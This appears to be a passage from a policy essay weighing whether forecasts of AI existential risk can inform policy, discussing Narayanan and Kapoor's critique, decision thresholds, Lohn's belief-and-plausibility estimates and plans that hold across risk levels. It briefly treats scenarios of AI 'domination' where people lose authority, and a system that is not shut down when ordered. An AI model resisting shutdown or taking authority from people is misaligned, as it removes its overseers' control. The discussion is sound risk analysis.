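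The rest is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on a graph. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons, they found much the same speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

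They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on very unlikely events, and by less than one percentage point, so it would take about a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

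The trillion is so large because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and so have different luck. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. A test of that size is feasible and could show whether a forecaster overestimates the chances of rare events in general, but it wouldn't show that her skill carried over to AI.

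In September 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding in a preface that the newest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to existential risk figures but think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

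Their argument therefore only slightly weakens a forecast of displacement, which can draw on data about jobs and pay, but it weakens a forecast of domination much more. In the worked example, the estimate for domination depends most on the chance that people keep authority, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

### Replies to the objection

The usual reply is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost $100 trillion, or roughly a year of world output. The measure is worth its cost if

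p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $50 billion, so p > 0.5%.

An official who rejects the measure because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as one who puts it below 0.5%. A researcher quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore starts with the decision and works out which probabilities would change it. As with the pension taxes, an official would then need only to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

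This doesn't answer the point about legitimacy. People who would lose by the measure can still ask why they should accept the official's guess. But uncertainty affects both sides of the argument, as a reader of the 2024 essay pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. That is also a judgement about the probability of something unprecedented, and it is no better supported by a validated model than the forecasts they reject.

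Another reader raised the harder problem that AI has no natural "do nothing" case, which officials need in order to estimate how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids the comparison is easy, because the asteroid still arrives if we do nothing. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster can choose a baseline, such as "no new laws after 2026", but two forecasters who choose different baselines may give different estimates only for that reason.

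Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep numerical estimates but use more than one. Lohn's example is a die with three faces hidden and three showing, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so Lohn sets the *belief* in rolling a star at 17%. Up to four faces could have one, so its *plausibility* is 67%. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 33%, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

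The forecaster's 25% chance that people lose authority could mean a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 25%, if she thinks she knows all the relevant facts, or a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 85%, if she thinks she knows a fifth of them. In the second case, finding out more would be very useful.

Combining such judgements is difficult, though. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each answer represents ignorance, but a common rule gives 4% if the rest represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The method requires experts to explain what they mean, but officials would still have to decide what to do with a range from 5% to 85%.

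Some plans don't depend on a probability estimate. Sarma and colleagues recommend building up the government's ability to test AI systems, which would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They would trigger security measures as soon as a laboratory shows that a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses, provided governments have already created the unemployment insurance and retraining programs, which take years to set up.

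Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The two sides mostly disagree about measures such as restricting AI development, which would be vital if the risk is high but expensive if it is low. No plan does well in both cases, so a government has to judge whether the risk is high enough to justify the restriction. It could prepare the restriction in advance and impose it only if particular signs appeared, such as an AI company failing to shut down a system when ordered to. That works only if the signs appear while people can still act on them.
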